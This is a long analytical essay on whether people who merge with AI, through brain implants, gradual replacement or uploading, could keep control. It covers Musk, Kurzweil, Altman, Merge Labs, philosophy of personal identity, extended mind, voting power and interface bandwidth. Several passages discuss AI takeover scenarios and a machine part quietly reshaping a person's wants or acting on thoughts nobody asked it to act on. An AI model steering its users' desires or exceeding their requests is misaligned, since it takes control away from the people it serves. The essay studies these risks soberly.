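# Whether humans who merge with advanced machines could keep any guarantee over outcomes, and the comparison with a hostile takeover

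## Why merging with machines is proposed as a way to keep control

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, merging means joining a human mind to a machine so closely that the two think and act as one agent. Several prominent technologists recommend it as an answer to the worry that people will soon share the world with machines much more intelligent than themselves and will then have no say in what happens. They argue that if people can neither stay ahead of such machines nor be sure of controlling them, people should become part of the machines.

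Even if people could merge with machines, they might not stay in control. The result could resemble a hostile takeover, in which a buyer purchases control of a company against the wishes of its board. The old managers may keep their jobs for a while, and the old owners are paid for their shares, but neither group decides what the company does next. A person who merges with a far stronger machine might direct the combined mind, or might end up in roughly the position of those managers.

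### The worry behind the proposal

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The best-known argument that one could arrive quickly comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its human makers could, and the better machine could do the same in turn. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine ability that would leave human intelligence far behind.

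The argument gives a reason to expect machines to surpass people, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Progress could be slow or could stall if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If improvements come easily, or if thousands of machine designers work at once, machines could pull ahead before people have time to respond. Anyone who recommends merging as protection needs some view on the speed of progress, because people can only merge with machines that aren't already too far ahead of them.

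Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It also calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Much of the later worry about AI concerns that condition. Today the usual term is alignment, which means that an AI's aims fit what the people it serves want or value. Alignment is a little different from docility, because a machine could obey its owners' every order without sharing any of their values.

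Most work on alignment treats the AI as a separate system that people train, test and watch from outside. Advocates of merging propose making the AI part of the person, and hope that this would leave no separate system whose aims could go wrong.

### Three forms of merging

The shallowest form of merging leaves the brain whole and connects it to an AI through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. The AI runs on computers elsewhere and is a complete second system with its own way of processing information. Early versions of the hardware exist. Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Electrodes in his motor cortex, the region that controls movement, detect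 his intention to move, and a cursor moves in response. Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg. Still, a person who steers a cursor by thought is using a computer and has clearly not become a single agent with it.

Whether a device only reads from the brain or also writes to it matters a good deal for control. A device that only reads lets the person give orders faster. One that also writes can put images, facts or moods into the person's head, so the machine can affect what the person wants. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay for which Musk gave interviews, presents writing to the brain enthusiastically but also warns that a hacker could change someone's thoughts or vote without the victim ever finding out.

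A deeper form of merging extends the brain or replaces parts of it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher at Google, describes the best-known version in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. He expects that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to extra "digital neurons" in the cloud. The brain would gain software that resembles itself, which need not be an assistant with its own character. In the replacement variant, artificial components take over the work of living cells. Either way, a single train of thought would run partly in tissue and partly on machines, perhaps with no clear border between them.

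The proposal that goes furthest is uploading, which researchers also call whole brain emulation. It means copying a brain's workings into software that runs as that mind, with no living tissue involved. The human part of the merged agent is the copied pattern, and the machine part is whatever engineers then add, such as speed, memory, new faculties or a direct connection to other AI systems. Uploading alone would only put a human mind on different hardware, so keeping up with AI would depend on these additions. Kurzweil told StarTalk, a science talk show, that merging with technology will let people record what their brains are doing, which would be a first requirement for any such copy. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* describes a more limited idea of Kurzweil's, the "You 2", a simulation that draws on a person's messages, photographs, videos and conversations. It would imitate the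 person from those records, without reproducing the workings of their brain as an upload would.

These forms overlap. Musk, for example, proposes using the hardware of an interface, but promises that it will feel like having an extended brain.

### The case as its holders make it

By the figures in Kurzweil's chart, one dollar of hardware (in constant money) performed 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now performs about half a trillion. From this growth and the fixed size of the skull, Kurzweil concluded in an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that people will do part of their thinking in the cloud, much as they already do with phones, but without the delay of typing. Kurzweil calls the result the Singularity and has dated it to 2045 since 2005. To people who fear a contest with AI, Kurzweil replies that AI is "not an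 alien invasion" but comes from within human culture, like every tool since the first stick used to reach a higher branch. Kurzweil told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that "it's all going to be the same thing" by the end of the process, and that nobody will be able to tell which part of them had a given thought.

Kurzweil's case for merging is mainly about becoming more than human, and only secondarily about control. When the Science Friday interviewer asked whether AI needs checks or will take people over, Kurzweil talked about industry guidelines and companies' fear of liability. That answer is sensible given his timeline. According to the publisher, Penguin, *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s and the direct connection of brains to AI by 2045. On those dates, superintelligence would exist for some years before the full merger, and something other than merging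 would have to keep people safe during that time. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that in 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a brain-interface start-up that wants to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose.

Musk's case for merging with AI is about control. In the Wait But Why interviews, he named two dangers: a small group monopolises the power of AI, or the AI itself goes rogue. On the second, he argued that AI will far surpass human intelligence, and that if the AIs are all separate from people, nobody can ensure that what they optimise for is compatible with human interests. He said that how separate they are depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between person and machine, and that typing with two thumbs on a phone is so slow that the AI will go on by itself. With enough bandwidth,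 he argued, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". It would be the person, and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

The proposal depends heavily on Musk's comparison between a digital third layer and the cortex. The limbic system, an older set of brain structures, produces hunger, anger and lust, while the newer cortex handles reasoning. The cortex is much more intelligent, yet people use much of that intelligence for satisfying those urges. If a digital layer served the cortex in the same way, the older and weaker parts of the brain would still set the goals. Wait But Why's own account of the brain is less reassuring, because it depicts the two layers fighting over a bag of sweets, with the cortex convinced that the limbic system is wrong about what is good for the body. The comparison also assumes that a layer engineers add in a few years would come to serve the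 cortex the way the cortex came to serve the limbic system over a very long period of evolution.

Musk also argues that merging would prevent a monopoly. He wants billions of "human-AI symbiotes" to decide about the future together, because if everyone has superhuman powers, no one person can do much harm. In the Axios interview *Elon Musk*, he spoke of a "democratization of intelligence" and compared people who fall behind to the gorillas and chimpanzees that humans have pushed into small corners of the world. But wide distribution does not obviously require merging, since billions of people with separate, obedient and roughly equal AI systems would also check one another. Merging is supposed to make the AI obedient, and that claim depends on the argument about bandwidth.

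When Wait But Why objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than the person attached to it, Musk answered that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but that it would improve matters and was "directionally correct". He said the alternative was to live as something like a house cat, and that being a house cat would be a good outcome.

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a short essay that same year, *The Merge*, that superhuman AI will happen unless humanity destroys itself first. He expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, because only one can be. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario", in which humans and AI form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, humans may serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a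 larger one and then has nothing more to do.

Altman's idea of a merge is much looser than Musk's. It could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Friendship would leave two separate agents, so the argument from conflict between species would still apply. Altman also holds that the merge began years ago, but his evidence is odd in an argument for merging. He writes that phones "control us", that feeds determine how people feel, and that search engines determine what they think, and he admits that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. If these are the early stages of the merge, the machine part has already had much of the control. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a later essay in which Altman still writes that "the merge happens slowly".

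The policy writer Dean Ball makes a more modest case, that augmenting the brain could help humans keep pace with AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, Ball expects everyone to have one expert AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten, then of a thousand, and doubts that an unaided mind could direct them all. Ball thinks augmentation, probably with devices worn outside the skull, is likely the only way to cope, and that humans "may well lose our primacy" if they do not try it. Ball admits that nobody knows whether trying would be enough.

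The most recent statement of this proposal is Naomi Bashkansky's *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026). Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI on July 23, 2026 and started the next day at Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. Bashkansky imagines that in 2027 a user wearing a headband will glance at an AI agent's work and feel vaguely annoyed by a paragraph, and Conduit's model will turn the annoyance into a written request for a new one. By 2030 in this scenario, AI companies have trained their systems to take in encoded thoughts directly, without text, and Conduit has begun work on writing to the brain. By 2035 the AI is no longer "other" (Bashkansky links the word to Musk's interview) and feels like a sixth sense and another limb. Bashkansky likes that this is "literally a human-in-the-loop vision", in which AI empowers people instead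 of replacing them.

Control is a welcome feature here, but perhaps not the main motive. Bashkansky sums up the reasons for joining as the audacious vision, the brilliant people and the fun problems. In the 2027 scene, the user briefly thinks about a lunch with a job candidate while making coffee. The agent receives the thought, works out what might be useful for the lunch, decides that a certain chart needs updating, and sets another agent to work on it. The user never asked for the chart. It may be just what the user would have wanted, in which case the system is a good assistant, but the machine decided what to do with the user's stray thought.

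### Merge Labs

For years, the merge was discussed mainly in essays and interviews. On January 15, 2026, a company called Merge Labs announced its launch with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity", alongside the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. Outlook Business' *What Is Merge Labs?* cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI was among the largest contributors and that the round valued the company at around $850 million.

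The founders want to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can, with less surgery. They told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that they plan to observe neurons with ultrasound, which penetrates many centimetres into the brain, and to introduce proteins that make the neurons' activity easier to detect. They have not said how they would deliver the proteins. The company will begin with medical trials and hopes eventually to make a product that a great many people would choose to use.

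Blania founded the company more because of AI than medicine. Blania expects very capable AI systems, possibly soon, and told Core Memory that a device to help people use them for imagination and understanding is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do whatever a human mind can). That is an argument about making AI meaningful to people. Neither Blania's remarks nor OpenAI's announcement includes the claim in Altman's essay that a merge would avert a conflict between species. OpenAI presents the interface as a more direct way for people to express intent, and says it will need its own AI to interpret that intent from weak and noisy signals. So a company that builds AI is also helping to build the channel through which people would direct it, and software would interpret what a person wants before producing a command.

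Serious investors think better interfaces are worth a long wait, judging by the money they have committed. Observer quotes Merge Labs as thinking about the effort "in decades rather than years". Others are following on a smaller scale. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech, whose founder had helped start the non-profit from which Merge Labs drew its ultrasound researchers, has raised $13.5 million for a wearable ultrasound device. None of this is evidence that merged people would keep control, because investors can profit from a brain interface that gives its users no control over outcomes.

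### The premises

Kurzweil, Musk, Altman and Bashkansky have different motives and different technologies in mind, and none of them presents the case as a formal argument. Four things have to be true for their starting points to support the conclusion that people who merge will keep control.

1. Merging can come in time, before machines that nobody has merged with are able to settle the outcome on their own.
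2. The human part will still matter, so that what the merged agent does would change if the human part wanted something else.
3. The joint mind will hold human values.
4. No conflict remains once there is one agent where there used to be two.

Musk explicitly makes timing a premise, saying that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. According to Infobae, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials by October 2026, at least 21 of them from Neuralink.

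Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. Suppose designers gave the machine part an excellent copy of a person's values and the living brain then did nothing. The person might have liked the outcome, but would have no hand in it and could not correct it after a change of mind. Or suppose the human part kept the deciding vote while the machine part, through a channel that writes to the brain as well as reading from it, gradually altered what the human part voted for. Musk's comparison with the limbic system is meant to support both premises, which would require the old layer to keep both its say and its own desires.

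Strad, a recent graduate who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, states premise 3 most plainly, suggesting that an AI that is part of a person would have objectives "intrinsically tied to ours", more firmly than if engineers had programmed them in. Strad calls this an intuition. Critics reply that putting an unaligned AI inside the body would not align it.

Premise 4 is Altman's, and "one team" could mean either peace within each merged person, whose parts no longer have conflicting goals, or peace among everybody, which is what ending a conflict between species would require. Musk's future contains billions of merged agents, who could quarrel as people do now, but with much more powerful weapons. It would presumably also contain some people who never merged. Ball hopes that anyone will be able to refuse, for medical, family or religious reasons, and Ball's greatest worry about the proposal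 is that this may not be possible.

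## What a guarantee is, and how it differs from surviving, keeping one's values and having a share

When advocates of merging promise that people will keep control, they could mean several things. A person who merges might go on existing as the same person. Their values might go on guiding the joint agent. They might hold a share in it, meaning a formal stake such as a fraction of its votes, its computing power or its gains. Or they might have influence, the degree to which the outcome would change if the human part wanted something else. A guarantee is an assurance that an outcome will respect someone's interests, and an assurance about one of these four things does not extend to the rest. Each can exist alone:

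- A woman keeps her living brain and her memories, so she still exists. But a channel that writes to her brain has replaced everything she cared about, and the machine part ignores her and owes her nothing.
- A man dies in surgery just after engineers have copied his values into a machine, which acts on them faithfully for centuries. He had a say at the moment of copying, like someone who writes a will, but nobody can now amend it on his behalf.
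- Circuits have replaced so much of a brain that the person has died, and the successor wants different things. The successor still casts the 49 votes that a contract reserves for the human part, and the machine part wins every time with 51.
- A scrap of a dead person's brain tissue survives inside the joint agent. It has no votes, and its urges are nothing like the person's old values, but the machine part acts on whatever the tissue signals.

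In the last case, the human part has real influence, but the person who merged is no longer there to benefit from it. Anyone who merges for the sake of control therefore also has to ask whether they would survive.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who merge radically with AI may end their own lives without knowing it. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she begins with rival theories of what a person is. On the psychological continuity theory, a person is a configuration of memories and mental abilities, which could in principle move to silicon. On brain-based materialism, a person is a particular brain and body, and nothing made of other material could be that person. On the no-self view, there is no person to survive.

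Kurzweil and many other advocates of merging hold a computational version of the psychological theory, which Schneider calls patternism. They think a person is the pattern of processing in the brain and survives wherever the pattern does. Schneider's counterexample comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and load the result into an android. The android takes over his legal identity and possessions, but Jake is still alive and still ill. Both have the pattern and they are clearly two people, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Patternists could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, but then, by Schneider's reasoning, neither the android nor any other upload would be the person who was scanned.

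Jake also illustrates how survival and a share can separate, because he survives with his values intact while the android gets everything he owned.

The duplication argument works well against copying, but less clearly against rebuilding a brain piece by piece inside the skull, since that brain follows a continuous path. Schneider has two other worries about gradual merging, which she described to Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* She imagined a shop that sells a bundle of enhancements called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the self depends on a working brain, a customer who replaces too much of it will die at some point. If microchips can't support consciousness, the customer's experience will diminish or end. Nobody knows where those points are. Schneider's *The Future of the Mind* presents the same puzzle through someone who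 adds a chip for working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and then keeps adding enhancements.

Schneider is convinced that uploading would create only a double, but she considers brain chips a gamble. She told Horgan that she would stick to slow, biological enhancements to be safe, though she might try some chips if she had only a month to live.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, gives a careful defence of gradual replacement. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supposes that every month 1% of a man's brain gives way to silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months no living tissue remains. The argument that the man, Dave, is still there has two premises:

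1. In each month, the person after the replacement is the same person as before it.
2. If that holds for every month, the person at the end is Dave.

The second premise holds because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill a person. Chalmers then shrinks the steps to single neurons, and points out that if losing one neuron could kill, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people all the time. He adds that if Dave stays conscious throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the beginning of the process to the end.

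Chalmers also sets out a case against uploading. Suppose a scan leaves the original brain unharmed, so that BioDave, the original, exists alongside DigiDave, the upload. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But then it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers says he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain all at once, but is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He also cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% towards the view that the traveller dies.

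Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, objects that surviving each monthly step doesn't imply surviving all of them. A person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of about that size, but it doesn't follow that anyone could survive with a brain made of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, preserve the brain's functions, but Weir argues that relying on this difference assumes what Chalmers set out to prove, namely that a person survives if the functions do. The stream of consciousness doesn't settle the matter either, because it might begin as Dave's and end as someone else's. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a book that can exist in many copies, and that Chalmers's own argument fails because he doesn't treat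 minds that way. These are good reasons to deny that Chalmers has proved survival, but they don't show that Dave dies.

For the question of control, it matters more that Chalmers's circuits exactly duplicate the tissue they replace, whereas someone who merges to keep up with AI wants parts that work better. Chalmers thinks a person could survive that too, if components are replaced one at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But a hundred small changes can add up to a very large one. A pacifist could become a warmonger this way and remain the same person throughout, as sometimes happens in ordinary lives. So even if Chalmers is right about survival, the merged person's original values may not last.

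### Whether survival is what matters

Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity strongly influenced Chalmers's discussion, doubted that the question of survival deserves so much weight. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They could do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of his brain, or they could remove all the cells before inserting any replicas. On a common view, he survives the gradual replacement but dies if the surgeons remove everything first. Yet the patient who wakes up has the same cells in the same arrangement either way, and only the order of removal and insertion differs. Parfit concludes that if his ceasing to exist consists only in that difference, it doesn't matter.

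His other main argument is about division. Suppose surgeons destroy half of Parfit's brain and transplant the other half into a new body, and suppose half a brain is enough for a normal mental life. Then he survives. Now suppose they instead transplant each half into a different body, and two people wake up. They can't both be Parfit, since they are not each other, and neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is Parfit. But his relation to each is the same as it was when only one half survived, and that relation was good enough to count as survival. Parfit infers that people have reason to care mostly about psychological continuity, not identity. Psychological continuity consists of the links of memory, intention and character that normally connect the stages of a life, and these links can be stronger or weaker.

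Philosophers still dispute the argument from division. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, argues that it fails on the reading Parfit intended and develops a version meant to succeed. Muñoz-Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, defends the argument against Noonan, who holds that it must fail. Noonan builds on Olson's earlier claim that the argument is inconsistent with Parfit's own view of what exists.

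If Parfit is right, someone who fears that merging would kill them has less to fear, but also less to gain. Weir points out that people want to become enhanced beings because they want to live that life themselves, which makes sense only if identity is a deep fact. But they believe they can become such beings because they take identity to be a matter of continuing patterns, and by Parfit's reasoning, identity of that kind isn't worth caring about. If they decide to care about the continuity itself, Weir argues, they should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible. Small changes, though, are unlikely to be enough for anyone who merges to keep pace with superintelligence.

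### Whether a part of the mind is under its control

Some philosophers think minds already include tools, without any surgery. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, began with the video game Tetris, in which a player must fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process outside the head is thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

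Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga recalls the address from memory. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They counted the notebook entry as a belief because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily get at what is in it, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were less sure that this condition is necessary. They concluded that the notebook is part of Otto himself.

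By these tests, bandwidth matters much less than Musk supposed when he said that a fast enough connection would stop the AI from being "other". Clark and Chalmers imagined a woman, Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her mind. She still believes what she remembers, as long as she can retrieve it without a struggle. A trusted AI could therefore become part of someone's mind through a slow connection, and even a fast connection might not be enough if the person distrusts the AI.

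But Otto may have little control over his notebook. Clark and Chalmers described a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks to the wrong street. He would have done the same if an enemy had written the entry. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in the notebook, but the answer hardly affects his control, because he would act on the entry either way.

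Automatic trust makes a person easier to steer. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the theory, Clark explains that for a tool to count as part of the mind, its user shouldn't normally scrutinise what it supplies and should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. He excluded Google on a phone because it fails this test. An AI would likewise become part of the user's mind only when the user stopped checking its answers. People don't check their own memories either, and don't think memory has taken them over, but an AI, unlike memory, has a manufacturer who can update it. A notebook is also safer than an AI in one way, because it can't write its own entries.

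Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for creative work with generative AI. They place such work between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended processes, which draw on things outside the body. If someone accepts a paragraph that an AI proposed, it may be hard to say who intended it. A person could also form wants by accepting suggestions, and later believe those wants were entirely their own.

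*Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's answer to the worry that the tool might take charge, which is that in an extended mind the living organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". But "currently" limits this claim to present-day tools, and a machine could become the more active part. The paper also challenges the assumption that a human must be at the centre, and considers machine cognition that extends into people. An AI of this kind might consult a human as Otto consults his notebook. The human would then be part of a mind but have about as little influence over its aims as the notebook has over Otto's.

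### Why a share is not influence

A contract might give the human part a fixed share of the votes in each of the joint mind's decisions. Real brains and machines don't vote, but voting is the simplest way to see how a share can differ from influence.

Suppose the machine part has 51 votes, the human part has 49, and a simple majority decides. The machine part can pass or block any proposal alone, so the human part decides nothing, even with almost half the votes. If the human part had 1 vote instead of 49, the results would be the same.

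Now suppose three holders have 49, 49 and 2 votes. None has a majority alone, but any two together do, so the holder of 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. For any one holder, the other two can vote on a proposal in four ways. In two of these they agree, and their votes settle the result. In the other two they split, and the remaining holder decides, even if that holder has only 2 votes.

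The voting rule matters as much as the number of votes each party holds. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, the holder of 49 in the two-way case gains a veto, because 51 is no longer enough. The same change leaves the holder of 2 in the three-way case with no influence, because 49 and 2 make only 51, and the two large holders can pass anything they agree on without the extra 2.

| Votes held | Votes needed | Cases in which each holder decides |
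|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | more than 50 | 51 decides in 2 of 2; 49 in 0 of 2 |
| 51 and 49 | at least 60 | each decides in 1 of 2 |
| 49, 49 and 2 | more than 50 | each decides in 2 of 4 |
| 49, 49 and 2 | at least 60 | each 49 decides in 2 of 4; 2 in 0 of 4 |

These counts treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. The human part's 2 votes decide the outcome only when the two holders of 49 votes disagree. If they disagree often, the human part has a lot of power, but if they are copies of the same AI, they will probably vote alike and leave it with none. A vote also counts for less when somebody else chooses the proposals. If the human part may only accept or reject the machine part's plans, it could have a veto and still never get a plan it likes. A contract that fixes the human part's votes would also have to withstand pressure to reduce them as the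 machine part grows.

### How strong an assurance can be

Assurances differ in strength as well as in what they cover. The strongest is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system can't do a certain thing. Engineers might prove that an implant's software never sends a signal to the brain unless the wearer has approved it. The proof would hold only as long as the hardware worked as they assumed, and it would cover only what they could state exactly. Even "approved" is hard to define, since a machine that can alter moods might be able to produce approval, and "respects this person's interests" is much harder.

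An enforceable right is weaker, because others can break it, but it gives the holder a remedy. The remedy works only if somebody notices the breach and complains, and a court or other authority is strong enough to act. Existing law works tolerably well against companies and neighbours, but it might work badly against the machine part of a merged person if that part is cleverer than the court and has access to the complainant's thoughts. Legal rights over implants would help only if the means to enforce them survived the merger.

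High probability is the weakest form, and strictly speaking it isn't a guarantee, because it leaves the person with no remedy if things go wrong. It can also shrink over time. If an arrangement has a 99% chance of lasting each year, independently of other years, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. That is a worry for people who expect merging to bring very long lives.

Even a strong assurance is useless if it covers the wrong thing. Under simple majority rule, a proof that the human part will always hold 49 of 100 votes is also a proof that it will never outvote a machine part with 51. The stronger kinds of assurance may not exist for some things. Weir argues that if identity is a fact beyond the physical and psychological ones, no amount of computing power could work out from those facts whether a person had survived. A court could declare an upload to be the same legal person,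 as the law does for the android in *Mindscan*, but that would not reassure Jake.

### Whether the bar is too high

One might object that it seems unfair to demand a guarantee that a merger will turn out well, because people who never merge have no guarantee over the future either. Voters lose elections, everyone dies, and parents can't determine their children's values.

This is a sound objection to demanding proof. It would be unreasonable to reject every merger that came without proof, particularly if the alternative were worse. Schneider's remark about trying brain chips with a month to live applies here too, because someone who is otherwise almost certain to lose everything can sensibly accept poor odds. If unmerged people were about to lose all influence to machines, a merger that preserved a little of that influence might be worth a serious risk.

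But the objection also gives up much of the case for merging. Musk and others recommend merging because it is supposed to give people more control than staying separate would. If merged people are merely no worse off than unmerged people, that reason disappears, while the risk to survival and values remains. To be justified, merging has to increase a person's influence, or make it more secure, compared with staying separate, by enough to outweigh what the person might lose.

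Staying separate has some advantages. People who use a separate AI can sometimes notice that it has begun to serve someone else, complain about it and perhaps switch it off, because their judgement of the machine is at least partly independent of it. After a merger, the machine part may help to form that judgement, and a person whose wants it has altered might see nothing to complain about. Staying separate also usually leaves the option of merging later, whereas replacing a brain with circuits may be irreversible. But if the machines were about to advance too far for anyone to join them, people who waited could lose their only chance to merge.

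## Whether merging could arrive before superhuman AI

Whether merging can come in time to protect people depends on how fast brain-computer interfaces and uploading are improving, and on whether a faster link to a computer would help a person make decisions faster.

### What brain-computer interfaces do now

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial of its implant, the kind whose results a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. The trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that damages the nerve cells controlling muscles, can operate digital devices by thought, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work, up from 21 in January. Musk's plan requires billions of users, and if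 the number doubled every year, Neuralink would take about 25 years to reach one billion.

The usual measure of such devices is bits per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits among 1,024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's published figures, reports that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. In 2017 the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. So the best rate has roughly tripled in about nine years, if the tests are comparable, whereas Musk predicted gains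 of "orders of magnitude".

Neuralink's implant only reads from the brain. Some devices also write to it, but only simple signals. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives examples such as implants that stimulate the brain to treat epilepsy or Parkinson's disease, and electrodes that gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch. In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on an interface that would both read and write, though the patent isn't evidence that the interface works in people. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), neurons grown outside the body would lie on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read from these neurons, and light would write to them.

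Devices that need no surgery are much slower or at a much earlier stage. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that users of one such device managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, against roughly 5 to 6 with a computer mouse. Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil advises, wants to read from and stimulate neurons using nanoparticles controlled by magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is experimenting on mice and has shown only a non-working model of the cap. Merge Labs, which hopes to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, is working on a timescale of decades, Observer reported.

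### The argument from bandwidth

Musk's case assumes that people think much faster than they can type, so a faster connection would let them convey more of their thoughts. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people have very little more to convey, because they perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second.

Their method is to count the different actions a person could take in a given time, and to ignore variations that make no difference to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke might seem to carry several bits, but English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one. The typist's rate is therefore:

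2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. By the same conversion, 40 words a minute with a Neuralink implant is about 3.3 bits per second. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a research implant that reached 22 words a minute, or about 1.8 bits per second.

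Slow fingers might explain the typist's rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second. Thought alone also seems slow, since a player in Twenty Questions takes a few seconds to choose a thing, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single it out from about a million.

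Zheng and Meister's figure is approximate, and their own table includes estimates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in. They predict that Musk, with an implant, would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

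Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of how fast people process information left out the unconscious signals they use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Musk's case depends on a high conscious rate, because people would direct an AI through deliberate choices, not reflexes.

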